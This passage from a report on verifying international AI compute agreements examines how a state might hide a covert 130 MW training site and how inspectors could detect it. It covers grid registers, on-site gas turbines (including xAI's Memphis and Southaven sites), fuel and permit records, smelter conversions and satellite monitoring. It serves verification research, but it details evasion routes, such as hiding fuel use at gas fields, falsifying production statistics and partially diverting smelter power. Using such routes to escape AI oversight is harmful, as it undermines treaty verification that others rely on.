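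High-voltage lines are the most useful of the three. The state can change the figures in a ledger, but a building that draws 130 MW from the grid still needs a substation and a high-voltage connection. If the register describes the building as a warehouse, a photograph of the substation is enough to justify questions. The size of the equipment indicates the site's power capacity but not its actual consumption. This check fails where a large line already has a plausible purpose, such as supplying a factory.

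A state would also have to keep its false accounts consistent in every report that mentions the region for as long as the run lasts. This is manageable for one site if the verifier receives only monthly regional totals. It is much harder if the agreement requires hourly data for each substation, because a false figure for one substation must then fit the flows at all the substations around it. The secure comparison that Harack and colleagues propose, in which neither side sees the other's data, would need this level of detail to justify the effort.

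### What US rules on large loads make visible

The United States is starting to collect more information about data centers, mainly because events like those in Virginia worry grid operators. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC asked utilities in September 2025 to take specific actions on large loads. The utilities' answers showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. So a verifier shouldn't assume that a utility already knows what its customers are doing with their power.

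NERC followed up on May 4 with an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It calls on planners to collect each site's minimum and maximum load, how fast the load can change, how much of it is computing equipment, and what generators are on the site. They should also ask what the site is for, such as AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training site would trigger a new review. Utilities had to report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

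On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computational loads by December 31 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Under the August drafts, summarized in Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), owners would have to register their sites, state the expected use of the computing equipment, and update this information at least every 13 months. The owner of the main transformer would have to install recorders on its high-voltage side that could capture a site's response to a fault.

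These drafts require registration only for sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. In May, NERC was still considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. The 130 MW site would have to register under either version and the 10 MW site under neither, but the change could affect sites in between. The very large American data centers that Guidi and colleagues counted have a median capacity of 36 MW, so more than half would fall below the new 50 MW threshold.

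In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a state law from 2025, covers new users of 75 MW or more. They have to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could affect their plans, and tell the utility about their backup generators. Knowing about duplicate requests helps a verifier because developers often apply in several places for a single project, which makes it hard to tell how many sites they will build.

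In 2024, the US Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use in a survey. A mining company and an industry group sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

Very little of this information reaches the public or a foreign government. NERC gives federal regulators an anonymized summary of what utilities report, and its rules protect confidential details. A compute agreement could require the United States to share the register with inspectors, who could compare it with the list of declared AI sites. Inspectors would still need another way to find a data center that generates all its own power, because the draft definition covers only sites that receive electricity through equipment connected to the main grid.

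## Looking for on-site generation through fuel, equipment and permits

A data center that makes all its own electricity has no utility meter and no place in the queue for a grid connection, but it needs generators, and most kinds need a steady supply of fuel. Somebody has to sell the generators and deliver the fuel, and in many countries an official has to approve the emissions. A verifier looking for such a site therefore starts with equipment makers, gas companies and permit offices.

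### Generators that could supply 130 MW

The table compares the options for the hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The times assume that the building and the chips are ready.

| Source of power | Time to install | Fuel supply | What stands on the site | Outsiders likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines | Weeks, if the units are available | Gas pipeline | 8 to 10 large trailers | Owner of the turbines, gas supplier, neighbors |
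| Fixed gas turbines | About 3 to 7 years, mostly waiting for delivery | Gas pipeline | A power station on several hectares | Manufacturer, builders, gas supplier, permit office |
| Gas piston engines | Several months to 2 years | Gas pipeline | About 60 containers, or a hall of larger engines | Manufacturer, gas supplier, permit office |
| Diesel sets | None if they are already there as backup; otherwise often over a year | 24 to 27 tanker loads a day | About 60 containers and fuel tanks | Fuel seller, drivers, neighbors |
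| Fuel cells | Several months | Gas pipeline | Several hundred cabinets | Manufacturer, gas supplier |
| Solar panels with batteries | 1 to 2 years | None | About 10 square kilometers of panels and 400 battery containers | Anyone with satellite images |
| Small reactor | 5 years or more | Uranium, replaced every few years | A nuclear plant or a moored ship | Nuclear regulators, foreign intelligence |

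Mobile gas turbines, which work much like jet engines, arrive on trailers already assembled, so workers only have to prepare the ground and connect the gas, cables and controls. A typical unit delivers 15 to 35 MW. Eight units of 18 MW would cover the load, and a careful operator would want one or two more in case of breakdowns.

Fixed turbines use less fuel, especially in combined-cycle plants, but buyers have to wait years for them. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. That was roughly four years of work at the output it was working towards, about 20 gigawatts a year. A government could push its own order to the front of a domestic maker's queue. It would have much less influence over a foreign maker, which would also know about the order years before the turbine ran.

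A covert run might avoid this backlog by using existing mobile turbines. Oil companies, utilities and rental firms own many of them and move them from job to job. A verifier who asks only the manufacturers about new orders would miss them.

Gas piston engines are a slower but still practical choice. They come as containerized units of 2 to 3 MW or as larger engines of 10 to 20 MW that need their own hall. More companies make them than make turbines, so a verifier has more sales records to collect.

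Diesel generators are the hardest machines to judge from their presence alone, because most large data centers already have them as backup. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them from above as rows of small, pale boxes close to the main hall. Such a row would be odd beside a supposed warehouse but normal beside a declared data center. US rules generally allow owners to run an emergency generator for only 100 hours a year outside emergencies, whereas a training run would use it day and night. The best sign of continuous use is a steady delivery of fuel.

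Fuel cells convert gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, has offered to deliver 50 MW in about three months. The cells are quiet and emit almost no nitrogen oxides, the smog-forming gases that air permits mainly regulate, so neighbors and permit offices have less reason to take an interest. But they still need a gas line, and so few companies make them in quantity that one supplier's order records could reveal a large installation.

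Solar power needs no fuel, but it needs a lot of land. In a sunny region, panels average about a quarter of their rated output over a year, so the site would need 520 MW of panels to supply 130 MW continuously. At about 2 hectares per megawatt, including the gaps between rows, the panels would cover about 1,040 hectares, or 10.4 square kilometers.

The batteries would have to store 1,820 megawatt-hours to power the site for about 14 hours a night. A battery the size of a shipping container holds about 5 megawatt-hours, so the site would need at least 364 of them, and more to cover cloudy days. Battery losses would increase the number of panels needed by nearly a tenth. In a cloudy northern country, the panels would cover more than twice the area.

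Nobody could hide a solar farm this large from satellites. On the free European satellite images that the Federation of American Scientists used, each pixel covers ten meters by ten, so the panels would fill about 100,000 pixels. But solar farms are common. China added 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, more than 500 times what this site needs. A large farm would look suspicious if it had no line to the grid and an unexplained building beside it.

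Reactors take too long to build, unless the state already has one to spare. China began building Linglong One, a small reactor designed to deliver 125 MW, in 2021 and planned to begin commercial operation in 2026. Russia's floating nuclear plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, delivers 70 MW and took more than twelve years to build.

An existing nuclear ship could arrive much sooner. Most naval reactors mainly drive propellers and supply far less electricity, but Russia's newest nuclear icebreakers each carry about 70 MW of generators, so two ships could power the site. A reactor leaves almost no fuel trail because it runs for years between refuelings. But the world has few nuclear icebreakers, and foreign intelligence services would notice if two stayed in port for months.

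Companies' choices fit these comparisons. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* cites a report by CleanView, a firm that tracks energy projects, which found that gas accounts for roughly 75% of the power that data centers plan to generate for themselves. Most project announcements mentioned renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power, but the renewables were not due until 2028 or later, and the report's author put nuclear power a decade away. A state that needed power quickly would probably choose gas too.

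### How xAI powered its data centers in Memphis and Southaven

The best evidence on speed comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In June 2024 it announced a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, later called Colossus 1. An existing substation next to the site could supply only 8 MW. xAI brought in gas turbines, and within a few months members of the public discovered that it was running the site on 35 of them, according to the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) from the NAACP, a civil rights organization that has since sued xAI.

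None of the 35 turbines had an air permit. In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 that it wanted to keep, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes an xAI consultant's argument that temporary turbines need no permit if they stay 364 days or less. County officials agreed, although this contradicted a longstanding policy of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

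The mayor of Memphis said only 15 turbines were in use at xAI's site. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, sent a photographer over the site in an airplane with a thermal camera, and the pictures showed heat from 33 turbines. In July the county granted permits for 15, and xAI removed the others.

The Federation of American Scientists later checked the site on a satellite image from October 19, 2025. Its analyst recognized the turbines by their round exhaust stacks and square air filters, and by the way they stood in neat rows facing the same direction. She counted 12, which was within the limit of 15. (The Federation dates the first permits to 2024, but the accounts by DeSmog and Floodlight contradict this.)

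The image also showed three substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one, and the analyst inferred a similar capacity for another of about the same size. The utility's later announcements broadly confirmed this. But an ordinary daylight image can't show whether a turbine is running. The Federation also doubts that analysts could find large data centers this way without already knowing where they are, because the buildings may look too generic.

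xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale. On July 25, 2025, it told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it would bring temporary turbines to Southaven, a suburb of Memphis across the state line, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Four days later the regulator agreed that the turbines needed no permits, because each would stay on its trailer and leave within twelve months. By the NAACP's account, the first ones began arriving on August 1.

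There were 18 turbines by the end of October, with a capacity of at least 354 MW, and 27 by February 2026, with at least 495 MW. The plaintiffs say each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). Despite their size, the turbines ran while still on the trailers that had brought them, as the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* reports.

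Between March 25 and May 2, xAI added 19 more gas turbines, bringing the total to 46, according to Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* (2026). By the middle of May there were 57, according to Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*. None of these temporary turbines had a permit. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines on March 10, but those were permanent units that xAI wanted to add.

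Thermal cameras over the two sites gave a rough idea of how many turbines were running:

| Date | Site | Turbines on the site | Turbines giving off heat | Camera carried by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 33 | Airplane |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | 18 | At least 9 | Airplane |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | At least 15 | Drone |

The January pictures came from Floodlight. Two weeks earlier, the EPA had restated that such turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulator replied that the decision was still the state's. By April the EPA had taken no action, according to the Senate committee. The NAACP sued that month and on May 6 asked for a court order to stop the turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026). Residents have also sued over the noise, according to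 Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case against xAI, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI work that supports military operations. The judge refused on October 19. On October 30 she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls.

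xAI's pace in Southaven suggests that a state that already has turbines and a gas line could power the hidden site within weeks. At its average pace over the first three months there, xAI would have installed 130 MW in about five weeks. In spring 2026 it added a turbine every two days. At that pace, eight turbines would take 16 days. The case is weaker evidence of how long it would take to find the gas line or prepare the ground somewhere new.

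The xAI case is also weaker evidence that outsiders would notice. xAI had announced the Memphis site, and Musk posted about his data centers online, so its critics knew where to look. They could fly over the turbines, request the regulator's emails and go to court. Even so, Gillies writes in *Inside the reporting* that fences and trees hid the Southaven plant from most residents. Floodlight's reporter couldn't legally fly his drone high enough from a nearby park, so he eventually launched it from a neighbor's backyard.

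A foreign verifier would have none of these rights. Koopmanschap and Barten think large hidden sites would most likely belong to states, which can refuse overflights. A satellite could still have counted the trailers, which stood in the open, and an intelligence agency would have better images than the public. But by February the Southaven plant was nearly four times as large as the hidden site would need, and it kept growing.

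Even with all their advantages, the critics had out-of-date information. When the NAACP asked for the court order in May, it believed there were 33 turbines on the site, but there were 46. At the average size of the earlier units, the 13 it didn't know about could generate about 240 MW, nearly twice what the hidden site needs. The regulator had learned of the additions only that week, and its rules didn't require xAI to report them.

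Discovery of the turbines didn't cut off the power either. The October 30 ruling came 15 months after the first turbines reached Southaven, and even a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would have finished in about half that time.

### Following the fuel

Turbines can sit in a shed, but they need a constant supply of gas while they run. A 130 MW site would burn 20 to 33 million cubic feet a day, depending on its generators, and a high-pressure steel pipe about 20 centimeters across can carry that much. Workers usually bury the pipe, but the strip of land they clear for the trench often stays visible from above for months or years. The pipe normally joins the main pipeline at a small fenced station that measures the gas and lowers its pressure.

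The pipeline company knows how much gas each customer takes. In the United States, interstate pipelines also have to publish the amount scheduled for each delivery point every day, so anyone can see when a new delivery point starts taking 29 million cubic feet every day. Generators at a data center burn nearly the same amount all the time, whereas many power stations that serve the grid use more gas in hot or cold weather. The publication requirement doesn't cover local gas companies or many pipelines that stay within one state, and few other countries publish anything comparable.

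A verifier without data from individual delivery points can compare the gas entering a pipeline with the gas that known customers take out. As with comparing generation to metered electricity, how well this works depends on the size of the system. On a pipeline that carries 1.5 billion cubic feet a day, the hidden site would account for about 2% of the gas, which may be more than the meters' normal error. China uses around 40 billion cubic feet a day, so the site would account for less than 0.1% of national use.

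Gas use is hardest to trace when the generators are beside a gas field. The producer can send them gas before it reaches the sales meter, so no pipeline company or customer records it. Gas fields also have engines, compressors and flares that run continuously, so a few more generators would not stand out. Oil and gas companies worldwide flare about 150 billion cubic meters of gas a year because they have no economical way to sell it, and the hidden site would need only about 0.3 billion. A verifier can compare a field's expected output with its sales, but the operator knows the expected output much better than any outsider.

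A large existing consumer can also hide the extra gas. A 1,000 MW combined-cycle power station burns about 175 million cubic feet a day at full output and far less when demand for electricity is low, so another 29 million would hardly stand out on the pipeline's meter. To find it, the verifier would have to compare the gas the station receives with the electricity it sells, ideally for each day, which is possible if the grid's records have not been falsified. The same comparison applies to a captive power plant, which supplies a single factory, but the verifier must also know how much power the factory uses.

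Diesel is easier to spot in most places. If a tanker arrives every hour and takes 40 minutes to unload, a satellite image taken at a random moment has about a two-in-three chance of showing one there. Repeated sightings would be hard to explain at a warehouse, but not at a mine, port or fuel depot. A site supplied by rail or barge would need fewer, larger deliveries.

The price of diesel would not rule out its use. At $3.50 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $760,000 a day, or some $180 million over eight months, less than a tenth of what the chips would have cost.

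Customs data can help when a state imports its fuel or its generators. International trade statistics have a separate code for gas turbines above 5 MW, so a verifier could ask the exporting country where an unusual shipment went. Manufacturers monitor many turbines remotely to plan maintenance, so they may know which ones run day and night. But an owner can decline this monitoring, and customs data don't cover equipment already in the country. They reveal least about the United States, China and Russia, which make gas turbines and produce much or all of their own gas.

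### What permits reveal

An application for an air permit usually lists the generators, their fuel and their expected emissions, so an analyst can work out how much power the site could produce. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of Prometheus, a data center that Meta is building in Ohio. But Epoch AI starts its search with news, rumors and existing databases, and it warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 MW.

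Even an exemption can leave useful records. The Southaven turbines had no permits, but xAI's consultant emailed the regulator the turbines' models, number and arrival dates. The NAACP obtained the emails through public records requests and checked them against photographs.

American companies nevertheless keep much secret while they plan a data center. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of over 30 proposals in 14 states. In most, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide the real developer. Some environmental reviews avoided the words "data center" and used a process designed for smaller projects such as office parks. In Farmington, Minnesota, planning had gone on for six months before residents learned what the project was.

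These companies wanted secrecy for ordinary commercial reasons, and they often failed to keep it. In Mason County, Kentucky, officials refused requests for documents and wouldn't name the company, but a regional power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts for a data center by 2031. In Arizona, a leak to a local news site exposed an Amazon Web Services project. For a verifier, the size of the load matters more than the owner's name, and secrecy agreements seem to protect the name better than the size. But the Kentucky record existed only because the developer wanted power from the grid, and a site with its own turbines might never appear in a utility's plans.

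Governments have stronger means of secrecy than nondisclosure agreements. The US President can exempt a federal agency's sites from many Clean Air Act requirements for a year at a time, and a related law on hazardous waste allows similar exemptions. In 1995, after former workers sued over waste burning at the secret air base near Groom Lake in Nevada, President Clinton used the hazardous waste law to exempt the base from requirements to disclose classified information about the site. The exemption kept the details secret, but it was public and named the location. A state with weaker courts would not need to publish an exemption.

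A permit for 130 MW of turbines beside an undeclared building would be enough to justify questions. But the absence of a permit is very weak evidence that a site has no on-site generation, as both Memphis and Southaven show.

### Lawful data centers that generate their own power

Until recently, a large computing site with its own power plant would have been unusual enough to deserve a closer look. That is changing as data center owners build gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. The view that the spread of lawful on-site power makes an off-grid site less suspicious is largely right, because each new plant adds a similar site and gives a covert operator a commercial explanation for buying turbines.

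A treaty register would limit the damage only if it covered power plants as well as data centers, because a plant may be some distance from the computers it supplies. The turbines in Southaven, for example, supply Colossus 2 from across a state line.

An agreement could therefore require each party to list every generator site above about 10 MW, including off-grid sites, and say who uses the power. Satellite images could then reveal plants missing from the list, and fuel records could show whether the listed plants burned more than their stated users needed. The list would be long, since mines, oil fields, refineries and factories also make their own power, and some states would object to revealing how they supply their military bases. Without the list, a verifier who found ten turbines in a field could not quickly tell whether anyone had already accounted for them.

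## Checking factories that may have given their power to computing

A large factory already has a high-voltage line, a substation and sometimes its own power plant. If the owner stops production and installs computers, the owner doesn't have to apply for a new connection or buy turbines. The utility is used to supplying a large load at that address. If the computers use as much electricity as the machines they replace, neither the factory's bill nor the country's total consumption changes. People who debate covert training therefore often name smelters, steelworks and chemical plants as the hardest places to detect it by monitoring power.

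In online debates, the argument is usually that China could hide a data center in a steelworks, and many who make it credit Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the original interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Patel talked about aluminum. He said that the world's largest smelter, in China, draws more than 5 gigawatts, and he wondered whether outsiders could tell "if they stopped making aluminum there and instead started making AI there". He added that China could easily build ten more smelters to replace the metal. He made these remarks in passing and did not analyze what a verifier could check.

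Teague and colleagues come to a similar view in their study of underwater data centers. They think it would be easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and nobody would notice the staff coming and going. But they think such a site may be easier to find once it exists.

Companies often reuse factory power supplies openly. Google's first data center stood across from a former aluminum plant, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. The Information reports that Microsoft took over a Wisconsin substation that a utility had built for a planned Foxconn factory. Foxconn dropped the plan, and Microsoft's data center there now runs at more than 350 MW.

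Owners have a strong commercial reason to convert smelters. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites an estimate that a new American smelter needs power at about $40 per megawatt-hour to compete, while a data center can still operate at about $115. It is therefore not unusual for a smelter to close and become a declared data center, and a verifier should worry instead about a factory whose owner still claims to be making the old product.

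### Which factories fit best

The table shows how much of each product a factory could make in a year with 130 MW, the load of the hidden site.

| Factory | Electricity per tonne | Yearly output from 130 MW | Usual load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | About 14 megawatt-hours | 81,000 tonnes | Flat |
| Steelworks with electric arc furnaces | About 0.5 megawatt-hours | 2.3 million tonnes | Swings widely |
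| Chlorine plant | About 2.5 megawatt-hours | 460,000 tonnes | Mostly flat |

The aluminum smelter is the best match. At an arc furnace steelworks, computers would replace an erratic load with a much steadier one, and the grid operator could see the change. Steelworks with blast furnaces get most of their energy from coal, so stopping a furnace frees little electricity. Many of them also burn the furnace's waste gas in their own power plants, which would lose that fuel. Chlorine is dangerous to transport, so its buyers are often next door and would notice immediately if the supply stopped.

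### How much aluminum would go missing

A smelter makes aluminum in large cells called pots, where a strong electric current passes through alumina (aluminum oxide) dissolved in molten salt. The pots are connected in long rows called potlines. At 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, 130 MW for a year is enough to make about 81,000 tonnes of aluminum. Over the nearly eight months of a 10^27 FLOP training run, the computers would use enough electricity to make about 52,000 tonnes.

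Massena East, a smelter in northern New York, was about this size when it closed in 2014. In October its owner, Alcoa, agreed to sell part of the site to a data center company. According to 凤凰网, the closure removed 84,000 tonnes of yearly capacity, which corresponds to about 134 MW. The site's existing equipment can supply up to 435 MW. A factory's power connection can therefore be much larger than the factory needed.

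A state that diverts 130 MW from a smelter can accept the lost production. The loss would be 0.2% of output in China, which makes about 45 million tonnes a year, and 12% in the United States, where smelters made about 670,000 tonnes in 2024.

The state could also buy the metal. At $3,062 a tonne, the exchange price Century Aluminum (2022) reported for its second-quarter sales that year, 81,000 tonnes would cost about $250 million. Like diesel for generators, the metal would be cheap compared with the chips, but sellers keep records of their sales.

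Patel suggested making the missing metal at other smelters. Those smelters would need another 130 MW, so the country's total consumption would rise after all, though not noticeably in China. But the original factory would be using power without producing metal, and a verifier could look for that mismatch.

When a smelter really closes, its electricity use falls along with its output. The former Century Aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped in 2022. According to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026), the local power cooperative has since lost about $40 million in transmission revenue. If the smelter had secretly switched to computing, the cooperative would have kept receiving that money. Comparing metal output with electricity use would therefore expose many diversions, provided the verifier has honest figures for both.

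### What to check at the factory

Each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina. A smelter producing 81,000 tonnes of aluminum a year therefore receives about 420 tonnes of alumina a day, which fills nearly five 90-tonne rail cars. It sends out about 220 tonnes of metal a day, which fills about nine trucks. It also needs carbon blocks to carry the current into the pots. Satellite images taken over several weeks could show whether this traffic has stopped, but an alumina supplier's records would show it much more reliably.

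Converting a smelter to a data center would also change its workforce. The Hawesville smelter had about 628 workers and was the second-largest employer in its county, according to Fox News' *Kentucky aluminum plant cuts off production, lays off 600 workers* (2022). TeraWulf, which is now building a data center there for Anthropic, expects to need 800 to 1,000 construction workers and then about 95 permanent employees, plus Anthropic's own staff. Hundreds of former smelter workers would know that the plant had stopped making metal, even if the state ordered them to keep quiet. A verifier could also see changes in the number of cars parked outside.

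Converting a factory into a data center would require new equipment. A smelter's rectifiers, for example, convert the incoming power into direct current at hundreds of thousands of amperes, which servers can't use. The new owner would need different transformers and switchgear, as well as cooling equipment that a smelter wouldn't have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends collecting information from companies that supply data centers, because these buildings contain many specialized parts besides chips. Such records could reveal a conversion that the utility hasn't noticed.

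The same paper proposes adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking the design of nuclear facilities. For AI, inspectors would look for hidden rooms in declared data centers. At a smelter, they could compare the floor plan with the potlines and account for every large building.

Inspectors who can get near the fence could also sample the air. Smelters sometimes release carbon tetrafluoride, a gas that data centers do not give off. Finding it would show that some pots were working, but not how many.

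### How well satellites track production

Satellites already monitor industrial heat around the world. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses nightly infrared data to monitor gas flares and industrial sites that give off waste heat. Metal traders can buy similar information about individual smelters.

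Earth-i, a company that sells such a service, uses hot spots to judge whether each smelter is active. It says the data are inconsistent for about 10% of smelters, so it may class those as inactive too often. It uses smoke as a second check, and gives a copper smelter in South Korea as an example. Without that check, a verifier watching 100 working smelters might wrongly suspect about ten of having stopped. Earth-i also has site histories going back to 2016, which help to distinguish a smelter that has suddenly stopped from one whose data have always been inconsistent.

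Estimating how much a plant produces is harder. *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026) used 1,246 European satellite images of two steelworks in northern Spain, taken between 2016 and 2024. The researchers counted how often each part of a plant looked unusually hot and compared the yearly totals with steel production. They then estimated national production in 2024 from data up to 2023. The estimates for Spain ranged from 8.8% too low to 5.7% too high, depending on the method. For France they were up to 14.6% too high, and for Germany about 13% to 15% too low.

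The method also detected the slump of 2020. Hot spots fell from the year before by about half at one plant's blast furnace and by about 30% at the other plant's steel converters. A full shutdown should therefore be visible.

The accuracy for a single plant is much less certain. The researchers had only national production figures, which they divided between the two plants by capacity. They reported correlations above 94% in most cases, but they had forced the fitted line through zero, which can make a weak relationship look strong. TransitionZero, a research group that also tracks steelworks from space, can't properly test its estimates either, because it lacks production figures for individual plants. It also lists persistent cloud and the 20-meter resolution of the images as limits.

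These results probably don't carry over to aluminum. The metal in a smelter's pots is at about 960°C, but the pots have covers and stand inside long buildings, so a satellite detects mainly a warm roof. Finer thermal images may help. SatVu's *The Invisible Economy* shows an Australian nickel smelter and says the image reveals which parts are operating, but SatVu sells these images and gives no error rate with the example. Teague and colleagues put the resolution of the company's newer satellite at 3.5 meters, fine enough to separate one potline building from the next.

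A warm roof wouldn't prove that the smelter was still making metal. Nearly half of the electricity in a potline goes into the chemical reaction, while almost all of a computer's electricity becomes heat. The converted factory would give off more heat than before, though at a much lower temperature and mostly through its new cooling equipment.

### Stopping a whole smelter or only part of it

A state could free power by cutting only part of a factory's output. The table compares a smelter that cuts its entire output of 81,000 tonnes a year with one that cuts the same amount from a million tonnes a year.

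| Check | Small smelter stops completely | Large smelter gives up 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Output figures | The plant's whole output disappears | The drop could be ordinary variation |
| Alumina deliveries | They stop | They fall slightly, which only accurate records would show |
| Heat from the pots | All the potline buildings cool | Some pots cool in buildings that stay hot |
| Workers and trucks | Most of the usual traffic ends | Little changes |
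| New equipment for 130 MW of computers | All of it is needed | All of it is needed |
| Inspection | A short visit is enough | Inspectors must see every large building |

Every check based on missing metal is much weaker when a factory diverts only part of its power. The steel study's error of up to 15% would equal 150,000 tonnes at the large smelter, nearly twice the missing output. But the computers need the same space, cooling and supplies whether they take part or all of a factory's power. At a large factory, a verifier should therefore put more effort into finding the computers than into estimating production.

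How easily a shutdown can be seen also depends on the size of the potlines. Hawesville had five potlines that could each make 50,000 tonnes a year, according to Wittbecker (2022), in *CRU Aluminum*. Each would need about 80 MW at full output, so a hidden site using 130 MW would take the power of almost two. Two cold buildings out of five would be easy to see in a good thermal image. At a newer smelter, a single potline can make several hundred thousand tonnes a year, so the owner could free 130 MW by shutting down only some of its pots.

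### When the factory has its own power plant

A factory with its own power plant may have no utility meter to read. Alcoa's Warrick smelter in Indiana gets nearly all its power from the company's coal plant next door, S&P Global (2022) reported when Alcoa shut a potline there that could make 54,000 tonnes a year. The closure would have freed about 86 MW. Many Chinese smelters also have their own power plants.

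The verifier can still compare the plant's fuel with the factory's output. A smelter making 200,000 tonnes a year needs about 320 MW. If its captive plant burns enough coal to generate 450 MW and sends nothing to the grid, 130 MW is unaccounted for. Generating that much takes roughly 1,400 tonnes of coal a day.

Uncertainty about the smelter's efficiency limits this comparison. If the smelter could need anywhere from 13 to 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, the estimate for the 200,000-tonne plant is uncertain by about 23 MW either way, so the missing 130 MW stands out. For a smelter making a million tonnes, the uncertainty grows to about 114 MW either way, almost as much as the hidden load. Errors in estimating the amount or quality of the coal would add to this. Inspectors could narrow the range by measuring the current and voltage of each potline, but they would need access to the factory.

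### When the state controls the statistics

A government that hides a training run can also publish false production figures. It might report that a closed smelter is still working, or attribute the missing metal to several other plants. In China, either method would require changing the national total by no more than a fraction of a percent.

Satellites provide some independent evidence about national statistics. The Banque de France built an index of cement production from satellite data and found that it predicted official figures more accurately than standard forecasting models. This suggests that outsiders can detect broad changes in heavy industry before the government reports them. But the bank was forecasting official statistics that it had reason to trust, and a national index would not reveal a false figure for one factory.

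Trade partners' records are harder for the host state to falsify. If it buys 81,000 tonnes of aluminum abroad or stops importing 150,000 tonnes of alumina for the closed smelter, the exporting countries' records will show the change. These records would be most useful for checking a country with few smelters that imports its alumina, such as the United States.

Trade figures would reveal much less about China, which makes most of its own alumina and imports about 2 million tonnes of aluminum a year. The missing 81,000 tonnes would be only 4% of those imports, and much of the imported metal comes from Russia, which might not share its records with a verifier. They also miss metal that the state takes from its own stockpiles or recycles from scrap. An agreement could improve this check by requiring each party to report the output, alumina deliveries and electricity use of every large smelter.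 A state could still invent the numbers, but they would have to match its suppliers' and customers' records.

### How quickly a factory can free its power

Large factories can cut their electricity use within weeks, and sometimes within a day. In August 2022, the Chinese province of Sichuan ordered most of its industrial users to stop production for six days because heat and drought had caused a power shortage. It gave them about a day's notice. The neighboring province of Yunnan has repeatedly made aluminum smelters reduce output when its reservoirs were low.

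The Hawesville smelter stopped because of prices, not because the grid ran short. Steel Market Update (2022) reported that its power costs had tripled and put its output just before the shutdown at 195,000 tonnes a year, which corresponds to about 312 MW. Century Aluminum (2022) announced the closure on June 22 and planned to begin on June 27, and its quarterly results confirm that it finished in July. Within about five weeks, the shutdown freed more than twice the power the hidden site would need.

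A smelter could shut down in less than five weeks. It can switch off its current immediately, but the contents of the pots start to solidify after a few hours, and restarting them is slow and expensive. Owners shut down gradually to protect the pots, but a state that never planned to make aluminum there again could move faster.

Preparing the building for computers takes longer. Hawesville still had an energized substation and about 480 MW of available power, according to tED magazine's *TeraWulf Acquires Brownfield Sites in Kentucky and Maryland*, but TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 to $4 billion on buildings and other permanent works. A state could do this work while the smelter was still running and divert the power only when the computers were ready, so metal production would not drop until training began. Annual production figures could arrive after the run had ended, so a verifier would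 need figures at least monthly.

The state could also blame the missing metal on a real power shortage. If a smelter in Yunnan stopped during a drought, the verifier could check whether other smelters in the province had stopped too. It should also ask the grid operator whether the plant's electricity use had fallen, since a factory that has shut down to save power should not still be drawing 130 MW.

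## Looking from above for cooling equipment, heat and exhaust

Satellites are the one source of evidence that a host state can't close to outsiders. They make three kinds of measurement, which people debating hidden data centers often confuse. A camera records sunlight reflected from roofs and machines. A thermal sensor records the infrared radiation that every surface emits, which increases with temperature. A gas sensor detects a particular gas in the air from the wavelengths of sunlight that the gas absorbs.

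| | Ordinary picture | Thermal image | Gas measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
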